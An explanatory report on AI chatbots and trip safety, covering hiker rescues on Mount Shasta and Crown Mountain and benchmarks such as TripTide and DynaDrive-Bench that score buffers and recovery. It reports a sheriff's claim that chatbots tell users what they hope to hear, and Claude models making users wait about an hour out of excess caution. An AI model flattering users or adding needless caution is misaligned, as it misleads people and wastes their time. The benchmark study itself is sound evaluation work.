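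A few days later, the teenager gave CBC News a different account. He said he had spent three days working out the route with Google Maps and AllTrails, and had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack. According to Haro (2026), in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn’t to Blame*, he had then turned onto an unmarked route by mistake. A third version comes from a New York Times report, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026). He had used Claude to look for a new way up a mountain he had climbed before, but mistook the Widowmaker for the gully he meant to climb, and he did not blame Claude. That report does not specify which tool supplied which part of the route, and none of the three accounts reproduces his conversation with Claude.

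The reports agree more closely on what happened on the mountain. The teenager became increasingly aware that he was off course but kept going until the rock was too steep to climb, and by then he could not get back down. For some time he could have gone back the way he had come, but he lost that fallback by climbing higher. A trigger for turning back might have preserved it, such as reaching the first step he would not be willing to climb down. It is unclear whether any of the three tools suggested one. If he used Claude only for packing, the case is very weak evidence of how well Claude plans routes.

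### A new danger or an old one

Rescuers disagree about how much the chatbots matter. The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office, which handles rescues on Mount Shasta, called the hikers' reliance on Gemini "a critical misstep" and advised people never to plan a trip with AI alone. Sheriff Jeremiah LaRue, in comments published by Complex, said the technology "tends to want to give you favorable information". If he is right, a chatbot could be more dangerous than a guidebook, because it would adjust its answer to what the hiker hopes to hear. The conversation with Gemini could show whether this happened on Mount Shasta, but the reports describe the advice but not the hikers' questions.

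Meyers, whose rangers reached the party in Mud Creek Canyon, put more of the responsibility on the hikers. "It wasn't terrible information," he said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), adding that the hikers had poor mountain sense and made some bad decisions. He did think AI could make inexperienced people too confident. He told Peterson that the three deserved credit for trying to do some research, since many visitors do none, but then "kind of turned their brains off".

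Caleb Burns, a guide and rescue volunteer, wrote in SWS Mountain Guides' *The Call Someone Has to Answer* (2026) that the party's decisions were neither the best nor the worst he had seen. He sees no reason for hikers to avoid AI, which can help with a packing list or explain a climbing term. He thinks trouble starts when people use it in place of their own judgment, because it is not on the mountain to see the weather turning.

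Earlier rescues support the view that the problem is old. Three hikers once reached the top of Mount Shasta at about 14:30 and realised on the way down that they were running out of daylight. According to KOBI, a local television station, they "Googled a faster route down", lost one of their party and spent the night on the mountain. This appears to be the same rescue that MyRCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) places near the Clear Creek trailhead in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. Like the 2026 party, these hikers reached the summit too late, trusted a quick answer from a phone and got lost in the dark.

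In 2023, before the Crown Mountain case, North Shore Rescue rescued a hiker who had tried to follow a trail on Google Maps that did not exist. It was the second such rescue in two months, according to *A Hiker Is Lucky to Be Alive After Following a Fake Trail*. The trail later disappeared from the app. A false trail on a map is easier to correct than a chatbot's advice, because everyone sees the same trail and one correction fixes it for all of them. A chatbot generates a new answer for each person, so neither its developer nor a rescue team can simply look up the advice people get about a mountain.

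### How often it happens

These rescues drew wide attention. But reports of them, like avalanche accident reports, leave out the people who came home safely, so readers cannot tell from them how risky it is to plan a trip with AI.

The best figure for how many visitors use AI comes from Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming. Its superintendent, Chip Jenkins, told Peterson that the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Travel information could include where to have dinner, so the share who rely on AI for a route, a turnaround time or a water estimate is probably smaller.

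Rescues are rare. The U.S. Forest Service's *Mount Shasta Wilderness Climbing Ranger Report* (2025) lists one search, nine rescues and two deaths that year, in line with the average since 1997. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people tried to climb the mountain, and 11 of the 12 incidents happened there, or roughly one for every 500 attempts. Most people with a bad plan therefore get home safely, so a chatbot could leave spare water out of every plan it writes and few of its users would notice the omission.

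Meyers told Peterson that 2026 was looking like another average year, with about a dozen rescues. He knew of three incidents that year involving AI, but only the one at the end of August needed a rescue. In another, a woman was camping in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could. In the third, a visitor had an AI-generated map that put landmarks on the wrong side of a nearby mountain.

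We can conclude little from these numbers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 26% of climbers on Mount Shasta used AI and that it had no effect on their safety. About three of the dozen people or parties rescued in a year would then be AI users, though by chance there would be one or none in about one year out of seven. A single known case is therefore compatible with AI making no difference, and also with AI being harmful, since rangers may not have learned how the other parties planned their trips.

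The yearly total would not show much either. If using AI doubled a climber's risk, the expected number of rescues would rise from 12 to about 15. But a count that averages 12 typically varies by three or four from year to year, so nobody could tell the increase from an ordinary bad season.

Statewide figures can also be misleading. Peterson writes that search and rescue calls in Wyoming have gone down, from 466 in 2025 to 312 so far in 2026, but the 2025 figure covers the whole year and the 2026 count stops in October at the latest. If calls continued at the same rate, 2026 would end with about 385, fewer than in 2025 but slightly more than the 377 in 2024. This projection is uncertain because calls do not arrive evenly through the year.

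### What a single case is good for

A rescue can show that a certain failure is possible and which safety margin was missing. Based on the Mount Shasta case, testers can check whether a model includes supplies for the descent in its plan when someone asks how long a climb takes. This matters because eight of the 12 incidents in the 2025 figures involved a descent, according to the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Mt. Shasta Wilderness Search & Rescue Statistics* (2025).

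News reports are a poor guide to how common the failure is, because nobody reports on a hiker who asks Gemini about a mountain and gets home safely. The reports can also exaggerate AI's role. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes the Mount Shasta rescue in its monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026) attributes the stranding to Gemini's inadequate advice and leaves out the party's decision to keep climbing at 13:00. A similar entry based only on the first reports about Crown Mountain, without the teenager's later account, would have blamed Claude for a route that he may have planned with other tools.

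It is also hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The three hikers on Mount Shasta might have called the ranger station, learned about the noon turnaround and packed for a longer day. They might have relied on YouTube and AllTrails, which they were using anyway, and carried even less water. Or they might have felt less confident and stayed at home. A fair comparison has to be with the sources they would realistically have used instead, which may not have included a ranger or a guide.

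Better records would help, because the published statistics for Mount Shasta sort incidents by route, experience and cause, among other things, but not by how the party planned its trip. Everyone who enters the mountain's wilderness area already needs a free permit. If the permit form included a question about which sources the party had used, rangers would know how many AI users came home safely as well as how many needed rescuing. They would still have to compare parties of similar experience, since novices may be more likely to ask a chatbot and more likely to get lost regardless of its advice.

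The hikers' conversations with the chatbot would be the most useful evidence, because they would show whether the chatbot left out a safety margin or the hikers ignored one it had included. Asking the same chatbot afterwards, as journalists and guidebook authors have done for other trips, provides weaker evidence. The answer can change with the wording of the question, and the company may have updated the model since the hikers used it.

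## Travel itineraries scored for buffers and for recovery from disruption

Rescue reports leave out the trips that go well. Researchers avoid this problem with a *benchmark*, a set of tasks with scoring rules. They give a model hundreds of trip requests and score every itinerary it writes. A program can check each itinerary against a database of flights, prices and opening hours and count how many rules it meets, so nobody has to take the trip. The scores show how common a fault is, but only if the rules cover it.

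### TravelPlanner and a world without delays

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential benchmark of this kind, with 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The model being tested searches a database of nearly four million entries and writes a plan. A second model copies the transport, meals, sights and accommodation into a fixed format, and a script checks them against up to 13 rules. Eight rules cover common sense, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The other five cover what the traveller asked for: budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport. A plan passes only if it meets every rule that applies.

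None of the 13 rules deals with delays or spare time between activities. The database never changes, so no flight runs late and no ticket sells out after the model has looked it up. A plan can therefore get full marks with no slack, and naming a later train as a backup earns no credit.

The budgets even discourage models from keeping money in reserve. Xie and colleagues first set them by rules of thumb, but generous budgets made the task too easy, so they recalculated the amounts from the costs of plans that people had written for the same requests. A model that held back a tenth of the money for emergencies would have fewer plans to choose from.

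In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the tasks, or 4.4% when it was given the necessary information instead of having to search for it. Newer models do not necessarily do much better on their own. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports 1.5% for GPT-4.1. But some systems that combine a model with other software now pass more than 90% of the tasks. One system, described in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), passed 97.0% of the test tasks by having GPT-4 translate each request into formal constraints and a solver (a program that searches for a solution meeting all the constraints) produce the plan. Two systems that divide the planning among cooperating parts passed more than 91% of a smaller set of 180 tasks, according to *TriFlow* (2025) and *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026).

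We can learn almost nothing about safety margins from these scores. Leaving a spare hour doesn't help a solver meet the 13 rules unless one of them requires it. Later researchers have therefore changed the test. *PlanU* (2025), for example, adds random flight and train delays.

*TripCraft* (2025) added public transport schedules to make the itineraries more realistic, and replaced some pass-or-fail rules with five graded scores, for meal times, visits, location, the order of activities and fit with the traveller. On seven-day trips, the meal score rose from 61% to 80% when the model received extra parameters to plan with. That score measures how sensible the meal times are, so it doesn't show whether the day has any spare time.

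### Time slots that depend on one another

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, built 150 tasks around timed tickets, opening hours and restaurant bookings in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. An itinerary is valid only if every activity starts late enough after the one before it:

s_j ≥ f_i + τ_ij + δ_j

Here f_i is the time the first activity ends, s_j is the time the next one starts, τ_ij is the travel time between them, and δ_j is the time the traveller needs at the entrance for security, ticket checks or queues. If visitors consistently report 30-minute security queues at a museum in high season, δ_j is 30 minutes.

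The arrival buffer δ_j in Wang and colleagues' formula is the half hour the traveller expects to spend in the queue, so it provides no safety margin. If the queue takes 40 minutes, a plan that only just satisfies the formula fails. The researchers left out random delays so that a program could check each answer. They also blocked ticket slots until many tasks had only one valid itinerary. In those tasks, a model cannot add spare time without breaking a rule.

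The best model, GPT-5.2, produced valid itineraries for 32.67% of the tasks when it received the information as text and 19.33% when it had to read screenshots of web pages. People scored 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks. The models had the most difficulty with ticket slots and opening hours. With text, they met these constraints 27% of the time on average, compared with 40% for travel and arrival time and 42% for the minimum length of a visit.

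In *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2 attempted 30 tasks with five fixed appointments each. It produced 11 valid itineraries both with and without a structured list of every opening time, travel time and arrival allowance, so missing information does not explain the failures. A model that leaves too little time before a museum visit may have failed to fit the day's appointments together. A low score on *WorldTravel* is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores risk.

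### One trip, two ways of scoring it

Suppose a traveller has booked the day's last tour of an island castle, at 13:00. The ferry leaves at 11:55 and boarding closes at 11:50. The next ferry, at 13:55, is too late. The pier is a ten-minute walk from the station, so the traveller has to be off the train by 11:40. Trains are due at 09:40, 11:10 and 11:40. In past records, each train was on time on 70 days out of 100, up to 30 minutes late on 27, and between 30 minutes and two hours late on the other three.

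A constraint checker that uses the *WorldTravel* formula passes all three trains. Even the 11:40 passes, because adding ten minutes for the walk and five for boarding gives exactly 11:55. A simple buffer score could instead be the share of days on which the traveller would have caught the ferry. The last column of the table assumes that missing the tour is as bad as 240 minutes of waiting. It counts the whole buffer as waiting and adds the expected loss from missing the tour.

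| Train due | Constraint checker | Buffer | Buffer score | Waiting plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | Pass | 0 min | 70% | 72 min |
| 11:10 | Pass | 30 min | 97% | 37 min |
| 09:40 | Pass | 120 min | 100% | 120 min |

Unlike the checker, the buffer score detects the weakness of the 11:40 train. But it also ranks the 09:40 train first, although that plan costs the traveller the most. A benchmark that rewards buffers without subtracting points for their cost encourages overly cautious plans.

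The score also leaves out fallback options. Suppose another ferry leaves at 12:25 and takes 20 minutes. A traveller whose 11:40 train is up to half an hour late can take that ferry and still join the tour. The expected loss for the 11:40 train falls to about seven minutes, which makes it the best choice. A score based only on the 11:55 ferry would still be 70% for that train.

### UTP-Bench and the robustness of a plan

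Another travel benchmark, UTP-Bench, scores how robust a plan is, according to *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), which presents a test in a simulated city. *DynaDrive-Bench* bases its comparison with UTP-Bench on the latter's abstract. It classes UTP-Bench's data as city-level and notes that UTP-Bench covers crowding but not queues.

A robustness score is more direct evidence about safety margins than a pass rate on TravelPlanner, because an itinerary should not get a high robustness score just by fitting everything in. But if crowding counts towards the score, a model could score badly for sending people to a temple at the busiest hour, even if it leaves enough time between trains.

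City-level data could also make the score less precise, because it may not distinguish a punctual metro from an unreliable bus in the same city. Ashwini and colleagues describe their bus route in Tumakuru as less reliable than those in other cities, so a buffer that suits it could be over-cautious elsewhere.

The lack of queue times is also a limit, because crowding affects a schedule mainly through the minutes people spend in line, and a general measure of how busy a place is does not provide that figure.

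### Recovery after something goes wrong

In the ferry example, a traveller on the 11:40 train who arrives 20 minutes late needs a new plan. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write one. It added a disruption to each of 1,000 trips from *TripCraft*. The model received the original plan and a description of the disruption, and had to revise the plan.

The disruptions cover transport, accommodation, restaurants, attractions and a miscellaneous group that includes illness and forgotten documents. They have three levels of severity, affecting a single activity in 385 trips, a whole day in 359 and much of the trip in 256. Half the travellers are "Flexi-Venturers", who accept any change. The other half are "Plan-Bound" and want only the changes that the disruption makes necessary. If a restaurant closes, for example, the model may replace that meal but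 should leave the rest of a Plan-Bound traveller's day alone.

Karmakar and colleagues scored the revised plans on three measures. *Preservation of intent* is how well the revised plan still meets the traveller's constraints, measured by pass rates from TravelPlanner. *Responsiveness* is the share of plans in which the model acknowledged the disruption and made a meaningful change. *Adaptability* is how far the revision departs from the original in theme, distance from public transport and order of places, with smaller changes scoring better. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

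| Model | Responsiveness on 3-, 5- and 7-day trips | Revised plans that met every constraint on 3-, 5- and 7-day trips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90%, 82%, 80% | 29%, 42%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98%, 82%, 89% | 30%, 29%, 16% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76%, 50%, 100% | 18%, 6%, 3% |

In the version published in July 2026, Karmakar and colleagues conclude that models handle disruptions less well on longer trips. In the 2025 results, responsiveness falls steadily with trip length only for GPT-4o. Chance would not easily explain its drop between three and five days, but could easily explain the two-point drop between five and seven days, with about 330 trips in each group. Phi-4-mini responded to every disruption on seven-day trips, but only 3% of its revised plans met all the constraints, so responsiveness alone is a poor measure of recovery.

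The adaptability figures are also hard to interpret. When the trips are grouped by length, GPT-4o's average change in the order of places is between 2 and 11 points. When the same trips are grouped by severity of disruption, the average is 82 points for disruptions to a single activity, which make up more than a third of the trips. The averages should not differ that much between the two groupings. All three models date from between May 2024 and February 2025, so newer ones may recover better.

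Three experts also read 100 of the revised itineraries, and their comments are more informative about margins than the scores are. GPT-4o often added buffer time or a lighter activity after a long drive. In other cases it told the traveller to leave earlier but did not adjust the rest of the day, or replaced a closed attraction with a fallback that was also closed at that hour.

Revising a plan after something goes wrong is a different skill from preparing for trouble in advance. *TripTide* gives the model the disruption, whereas a planner has to anticipate what might go wrong. In the ferry example, a model could respond sensibly to the late train by moving the traveller to the 13:55 ferry and replacing the castle with a walk round the harbour. The revision might score well, but the traveller has still missed the castle, and an earlier train would probably have prevented that. Good revision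 is also of little use to someone who has no phone signal or has already missed the last ferry.

Some of the disruptions in *TripTide* are faults in the original plan. One itinerary scheduled a visit to underground gardens at 18:00, when it would be too dark for the tour. Another had no suitable transport for a party of seven. A careful planner could have avoided both. *TripTide* scores models on fixing such faults but doesn't measure how often their own plans would contain them.

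*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) uses a harder set of revisions. In 125 of its 500 single-disruption cases, no repair is possible and the model has to recognise this. Another 200 cases combine two or three disruptions, such as a lost flight and a lost hotel.

### Recognising that a request cannot be met

Sometimes the safest answer is that no acceptable plan exists. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called TravelBench to test whether models recognise this. Its requests come from users of Amap, a Chinese map service, and include 100 that a model could not fulfil, either because it lacked a necessary tool or piece of information or because the request had no clear purpose. The model's instructions were to reply with a special tag as soon as it recognised such a request.

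Kimi-K2 used the tag for 94% of the impossible requests, GPT-5.1 for 80%, DeepSeek-V3.2 for 51% and GPT-4.1 for 35%. The models that used it most were not always the best planners. On requests that could be met, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 83 out of 100, while Kimi-K2 scored 50 when it had to ask the user questions and 62 when it did not. A model that refused every request would score 100% on the impossible ones, so a high score on those is only useful alongside the results on requests that could be met.

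To select impossible requests, Cheng and colleagues asked three models whether each request was solvable and kept those that all three rejected. One of the three was a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. When what appears to be the same model later handled these requests as an assistant, it recognised only 52% of them as impossible. A model may therefore be able to identify a problem when asked about it directly but still overlook it while carrying out a task, and the same could be true of a missing buffer.

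*TREK* (2026), a later benchmark, sorts impossible requests by whether the route, a particular place or the budget makes them impossible. It scores answers with fixed rules rather than a language model judge.

Neither benchmark includes requests that can be met only if nothing goes wrong. The trip on the 11:40 train would be one if the traveller could not leave home any earlier. A constraint checker would mark the trip as feasible and count a refusal as a mistake. The most useful reply would give the plan, warn that the traveller would miss the tour on about three days in ten, and suggest another date or a later tour.

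### What a score on paper leaves out

A benchmark can reward fallback options if its designers write a rule for them. *PlanningBench* (2026), which covers travel, logistics and other kinds of planning, includes a requirement for backup plans for common abnormal situations. But such a rule is easy to satisfy superficially. "If the ferry is cancelled, visit the castle another day" is a backup plan, but it doesn't help someone who flies home the next morning.

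Most scoring also assumes that the traveller can keep to the schedule. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the traveller's experience, including fatigue. They found that the 18 models they tested favoured feasible but exhausting itineraries. A tired traveller walks more slowly and stops more often, so a buffer that looks sufficient in the morning may be gone by the afternoon.

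A single total score can also hide whether a model adjusts its buffers to the consequences of being late. TravelPlanner, WorldTravel and TripTide do not compare pairs of requests that differ only in those consequences. Such pairs would be fairly easy to add, since the researchers could keep the same route and timetable and change only whether a later service runs.

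## Plans carried out in a simulated city

Some researchers build simulated cities, where roads jam, car parks fill up and batteries run down, and have a language model carry out its plan there. This tests whether the spare time in an itinerary is enough when things go wrong, which the itinerary alone cannot show.

*DynaDrive-Bench*, published in November 2026, uses this method for a day of driving. The model decides when the user should leave, which route to take, and where to park and refuel or charge, but it does not steer the car. It can change its plan along the way, so this is agentic planning. In one example, the user has to take an elderly parent to a hospital appointment at 13:30 and be home by 15:30 with enough fuel for the next day. On the way, the user asks to add a supermarket stop. The plan that looked best on the forecast ran into a jam and missed the appointment. One agent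 had the user leave so early that they waited 45 minutes at the door and then came home short of fuel. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had the user wait at home instead and refuel on the way, and the user finished both errands.

### What the agent can see, and what counts as a finished day

The test has 144 days in twelve cities, seven of them in China and the others London, Los Angeles, New York, Singapore and Sydney. On 48 days the user has an appointment at a fixed time. On 49 they have an errand at a named place, on 34 they have an errand for which the agent also chooses the place (any nearby supermarket, for example), and on 13 there are two stops to fit together. Every day is stressful because of bad weather, disrupted traffic, scarce parking, low energy or several of these. On 71 days a crash closes a road, and on 51 the user sends a message partway through, such as a request to be home earlier.

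The agent has roughly the same information as a real driver. It can look up typical traffic, weather forecasts and announced road closures at any time. Only about one car park in five publishes how full it is, and those readings are 5 to 15 minutes old and slightly inaccurate. At the others, the agent finds out that there is no space only when the car reaches the entrance. It learns of an unannounced crash only when the car is within about 1.5 kilometres of it, and it never sees future crashes or messages.

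A day counts as finished only if it passes three tests. The user, the car and any companion must be back home, every required errand must be done, and the car must have enough energy for the next morning's drive. The user loses an appointment by arriving after a short grace period, 15 minutes for example. The request gives the length of the next morning's drive, which is 25, 35 or 45 kilometres, and the agent's instructions explain how to work out the energy:

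energy needed at home = distance × consumption per km × temperature factor + recommended minimum

The recommended minimum is 6 kWh for an electric car and 6 litres for one that burns fuel. This is added to what the drive will use, and the total is rounded up to the next half unit. Suppose an electric car uses 0.16 kWh per kilometre in mild weather and 25% more at 0 °C. A 45-kilometre drive at 0 °C then takes 9 kWh, so the car has to come home with 15 kWh. The rules allow a shortfall of up to 10% of the recommended minimum, so 14.4 kWh is just enough.

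### How the score works

A finished day can still be a bad one, so the researchers also calculate what it cost the user. They convert everything into minutes of driving:

cost = driving + 2 × (walking, queueing and most waiting) + 1.5 × waiting at the door + 2.4 × lateness + money

"Waiting at the door" is the wait before a fixed start, and lateness includes coming home after the time the user asked for. An hour counts as 50 yuan in the Chinese cities and 128 to 176 yuan elsewhere. Waiting at home before leaving carries no penalty. The weights draw on reviews of how travellers value their time, but the agents were not given the weights.

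The researchers then compare the cost with that of a reference planner, a program that knows every crash, queue and message of the day in advance. A day that costs no more than the reference earns 100 points, and every extra 10% halves the score:

score = 100 × 2^(−extra cost ÷ 10%)

A day that costs 10% more than the reference therefore scores 50, and one that costs 20% more scores 25. An unfinished day scores 0.

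The table shows what this means for the timing of an appointment, assuming the reference day takes 200 minutes, the reference arrives exactly on time, and nothing else differs.

| Arrival at the appointment | Added cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 min | 100 |
| 5 minutes late | 12 min | 66 |
| 10 minutes early | 15 min | 59 |
| 10 minutes late | 24 min | 44 |
| 30 minutes early | 45 min | 21 |
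| 60 minutes early | 90 min | 4 |
| 20 minutes late, appointment lost | day unfinished | 0 |

Within the grace period, a minute of lateness is penalised only 1.6 times as heavily as a minute spent waiting at the door. With these penalties, the formula for sizing a buffer implies that a traveller should be on time for about 62% of appointments. This may explain why the reference planner, which has full information about the day, was on time for only 66%. It considers departures ten minutes apart, and arriving three minutes late is penalised less than arriving seven minutes early. An agent without full information needs a larger buffer than this, because arriving after the grace period loses every point.

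### Eight agents and two simple planners

The researchers tested eight language models: three from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic and three from Chinese companies. They also ran two simple programs. One, called the fixed plan, follows the schedule that is best according to the forecast and doesn't check live conditions. The other, called the online replanner, uses live information and recalculates by fixed rules whenever something interrupts the trip.

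| Planner | Score | Days finished, of 144 | Appointments on time | Average wait at the door | Days lost on next-day energy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 143 | 93% | 7 min | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 138 | 72% | 12 min | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 138 | 89% | 16 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 134 | 95% | 26 min | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 131 | 96% | 26 min | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 | 125 | 71% | 13 min | 12 |
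| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 73 | 72% | 19 min | 41 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15 | 115 | 63% | 14 min | 16 |
| Fixed plan | 37 | 113 | 33% | 1 min | 6 |
| Online replanner | 41 | 125 | 38% | 1 min | 0 |
| Reference planner | 100 | 144 | 66% | 1 min | 0 |

The waits are averages over all finished days, including days without an appointment. The four agents that scored between 36 and 40 are too close to rank with any confidence.

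The fixed plan, which has no buffer, completes all 144 days on paper but completed only 113 (78.5%) when the simulator carried it out. Of its 31 failures, 21 were missed appointments. The online replanner could react during the day but still missed 16 appointments, because it also relied on the forecast to choose when to leave. None of the eight language models missed an appointment by arriving after the grace period.

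The fixed plan completed only 38% of the 50 days that the researchers call hard. That figure is not very informative, because they defined a hard day as one on which the fixed plan fails or ends with less energy than it should. The plan could therefore complete a hard day only if its energy shortfall was within the tolerance. The agents' results on those days are more useful. The five strongest agents left between one and seven of the 50 unfinished, although their scores were 10 to 18 points lower than on the other days.

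GPT-6 Sol's score of 51 also understates its performance. Its median finished day cost only 11% more than the reference, which was planned with knowledge of future events. Halving the score for every 10% of extra cost is strict, given that the researchers cite route-choice experiments in which most people changed route only for a gain of at least 30%. If the score halved for every 40% instead, GPT-6 Sol would get 74. The reference can also miss the best plan because it searches only a limited set, and GPT-6 Sol beat it on 20 days.

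### Too much buffer before appointments

The two Claude models were the most punctual agents, but they almost always set off at the earliest minute the user was free. Their users waited about an hour for fixed appointments to start, compared with three minutes for the reference planner's users. On days with a fixed appointment, both Claude models scored 3 out of 100, close to the 4 in the worked example for arriving an hour early.

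GPT-6 Sol's results show how much of this buffer was unnecessary. It delayed departure by 16 minutes on average, lost no appointments and was on time for 93% of them, compared with 95% and 96% for the Claude models. Its users spent 7 minutes at the door on an average finished day instead of 26. The longer waits therefore produced two or three more on-time arrivals per hundred appointments. By the benchmark's weights that is clearly over-cautious, though someone who has waited months to see a specialist might find the extra wait worthwhile.

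The Claude models don't seem to have calculated a buffer for each day. Leaving early does little harm on errands at a named place, where the user can start on arrival, and there Opus 5.5 scored 59, the same as GPT-6 Sol. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from days with a fixed start, when leaving early makes the user wait outside. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Luna also usually had the user leave as soon as possible. The wording of the requests may have encouraged this, because a user who says "I'm free from 9:00" might seem to want to leave at 9:00. But the models were told that arriving early means waiting and that time at home before the first drive does not count towards the trip.

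Models can also show caution by driving slowly. In *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models set a car's speed and choose its lanes in simulated traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol had no collisions in 112 tasks, but it averaged 11.4 km/h, the lowest speed reported for the leading models, and reached its destination in only 20% of the tasks where it was the only model on the road. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also had no collisions, but it averaged 16.8 km/h and arrived in 40% of those tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have driven faster without crashing. The test exaggerates how much its slowness matters, though, because the time limit was normally only ten seconds longer than the simulator's own driving program took.

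### Too little energy for the next day

The Claude models that were careful about time left almost no spare energy. Their median margin on the energy test was 0.06 to 0.09 of the recommended minimum, which is at most about half a kilowatt-hour or half a litre of fuel. In mild weather, half a kilowatt-hour takes the electric car two or three kilometres, so one detour could use it up. GPT-6 Sol's margin was 0.33, and the reference planner's was 0.39, which is about 2.3 kWh or 2.3 litres.

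Across all eight agents, 155 of the 1,152 runs ended unfinished, 94 of them only because the car had too little energy for the next day. GPT-6 Luna accounts for 41 of the 94, but energy alone also caused 53 of the other agents' 84 unfinished runs. Luna scored 53 when the car began the day with ample energy and 1 when it began with very little.

Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the next day's drive in all ten of its energy failures but never stopped for fuel or a charge. Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all eight of its failures and stopped in two. Both models planned to end with the largest shortfall the rules allowed, then used slightly more energy than planned. These failures became rarer in follow-up experiments, including one that reminded agents of the reserve and another that let them simulate plans in advance.

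One model may have left an hour too much time but only half a litre of fuel because it planned just to meet each requirement, without considering how much time or money a margin would take or how likely it was to be needed. Arriving an hour early meets the requirement to be punctual. Coming home with exactly the required energy meets the energy requirement, and stopping at a filling station would take time and money. *DynaDrive-Bench* does not test this explanation directly, and GPT-6 Sol, which had the same instructions, largely avoided both errors.

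The energy failures were also less serious than they sound. The required level includes a reserve of 6 kWh or 6 litres beyond the next morning's drive. In the example at 0 °C, a car that comes home with 14.3 kWh fails the test, but after the 45-kilometre drive it would still have 5.3 kWh, enough for about 26 kilometres more. Only three of the 1,152 runs ended with a car out of energy on the road. Energy added after reaching home does not count, so an owner who could plug the car in overnight would hardly notice many of these shortfalls. If these shortfalls had not counted as failures, Opus 5.5 would have finished 142 of 144 days.

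An older test, *DeliveryBench* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It has models work as food couriers who must manage their stamina, their money and the battery of their electric scooter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest earner among the seven models, often topped up when it had plenty and failed to act when it was about to run out. It restocked in time in 79% of cases, compared with 91% for the three people who did the same job. However, the people still had to stop about 0.9 times an hour because something had run out, compared with 1.0 for Claude. They earned over $50 an hour, while Claude earned roughly $30. Most of that difference came from using their time better, for example by picking up food while the scooter charged. Mao and colleagues also describe GPT-5 as more willing than Claude to finish a delivery on a nearly empty battery.

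### Detours and other fallback options

*DynaDrive-Bench* also shows how well agents use a fallback option. The simulator can replay a day exactly, so the researchers could go back to the moment an agent heard about a crash and compare its detour with staying on the original road. GPT-6 Sol took a detour in 57 of 60 cases. The detour was faster in 23 cases and slower in 23, and in most of the others the difference was less than a minute.

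The researchers conclude that such reactions rarely help, and every agent's median gain was slightly negative. But the average gain was positive for all agents except MiMo-V2.6-Flash, because a few detours avoided a road that was completely closed. A better rule for when to detour would keep those gains and avoid some of the losses. When an agent reaches a crash, the simulator shows whether the road is closed and until when, so the agent could detour around a long closure and otherwise compare the two routes before deciding.

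When a car park was full, agents could queue or drive to another one nearby. In the cases that the researchers could compare, most agents picked the faster option between 33% and 76% of the time, so some did worse than they would have by choosing at random. GPT-6 Luna picked the faster option all 13 times.

Agents also had two easy ways to protect an appointment but seldom used either. They can reserve a space at some car parks for a fee, which removes the risk of a queue. They can also phone ahead, and if the people at the appointment agree, they will wait 20 minutes longer before cancelling. The call takes no simulated time, though arriving late still lowers the score. An agent that would otherwise make its user wait an hour would often do better to call ahead and leave later.

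### What the results depend on

The test days are harder than ordinary ones because the researchers left out all the normal days, which made up about 40% of those they generated for the benchmark. If the fixed plan completed every normal day, its completion rate across the full mix of days would be about 87% instead of 78.5%. That figure depends on how often the researchers chose to make crashes and shortages happen, so it is not an estimate for a real city. They also kept only days that one of their own planners could finish, so an agent never had to tell a user that the day was impossible.

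Traffic in the simulator is fairly realistic. In the Chinese cities, 83% of simulated travel times on 537 routes were within 25% of a map service's times. The researchers had no such check for the other cities. GPT-6 Sol kept its lead in both groups of cities, with 55 points in China and 45 elsewhere.

The requests come from templates and are clearer than what people usually write. Every user gives the length of tomorrow's drive, so the energy reserve is a stated requirement. Most people asking for help with a hospital visit would not mention that drive, and agents that miss a reserve they have been told about may do worse when they have to think of it themselves. The simulated user also follows fixed rules and cannot have an open conversation, so an agent cannot ask, "Would you rather wait at the hospital or risk being five minutes late?", though the answer could improve the plan more than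 a better traffic estimate would.

The weights are averages and won't suit everyone. In the review they are based on, a minute of arriving early was about as bad as a minute of driving, and a minute of ordinary waiting was 1.7 times as bad as driving. The researchers chose a weight of 1.5 for waiting at the door. When they lowered it to 0.6, to represent someone happy to sit and read, Opus 5.5's score rose from 38 to 43 and GPT-6 Sol's from 51 to 56. GPT-6 Sol stayed in first place under every weight and halving rate they tried. None of these checks changed the rule that a small energy shortfall loses the whole day, which probably affects the weaker agents' scores more.

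Each agent went through the 144 days once, and four of them repeated 60 of the days twice more. Their average scores varied by no more than six points across the three runs, but results on individual days were less predictable. GPT-6 Sol finished 97% of the 60 days in all three runs, Sonnet 5.5 finished 73%, and GPT-6 Luna finished 43%.

### Tired travellers, queues and missing information

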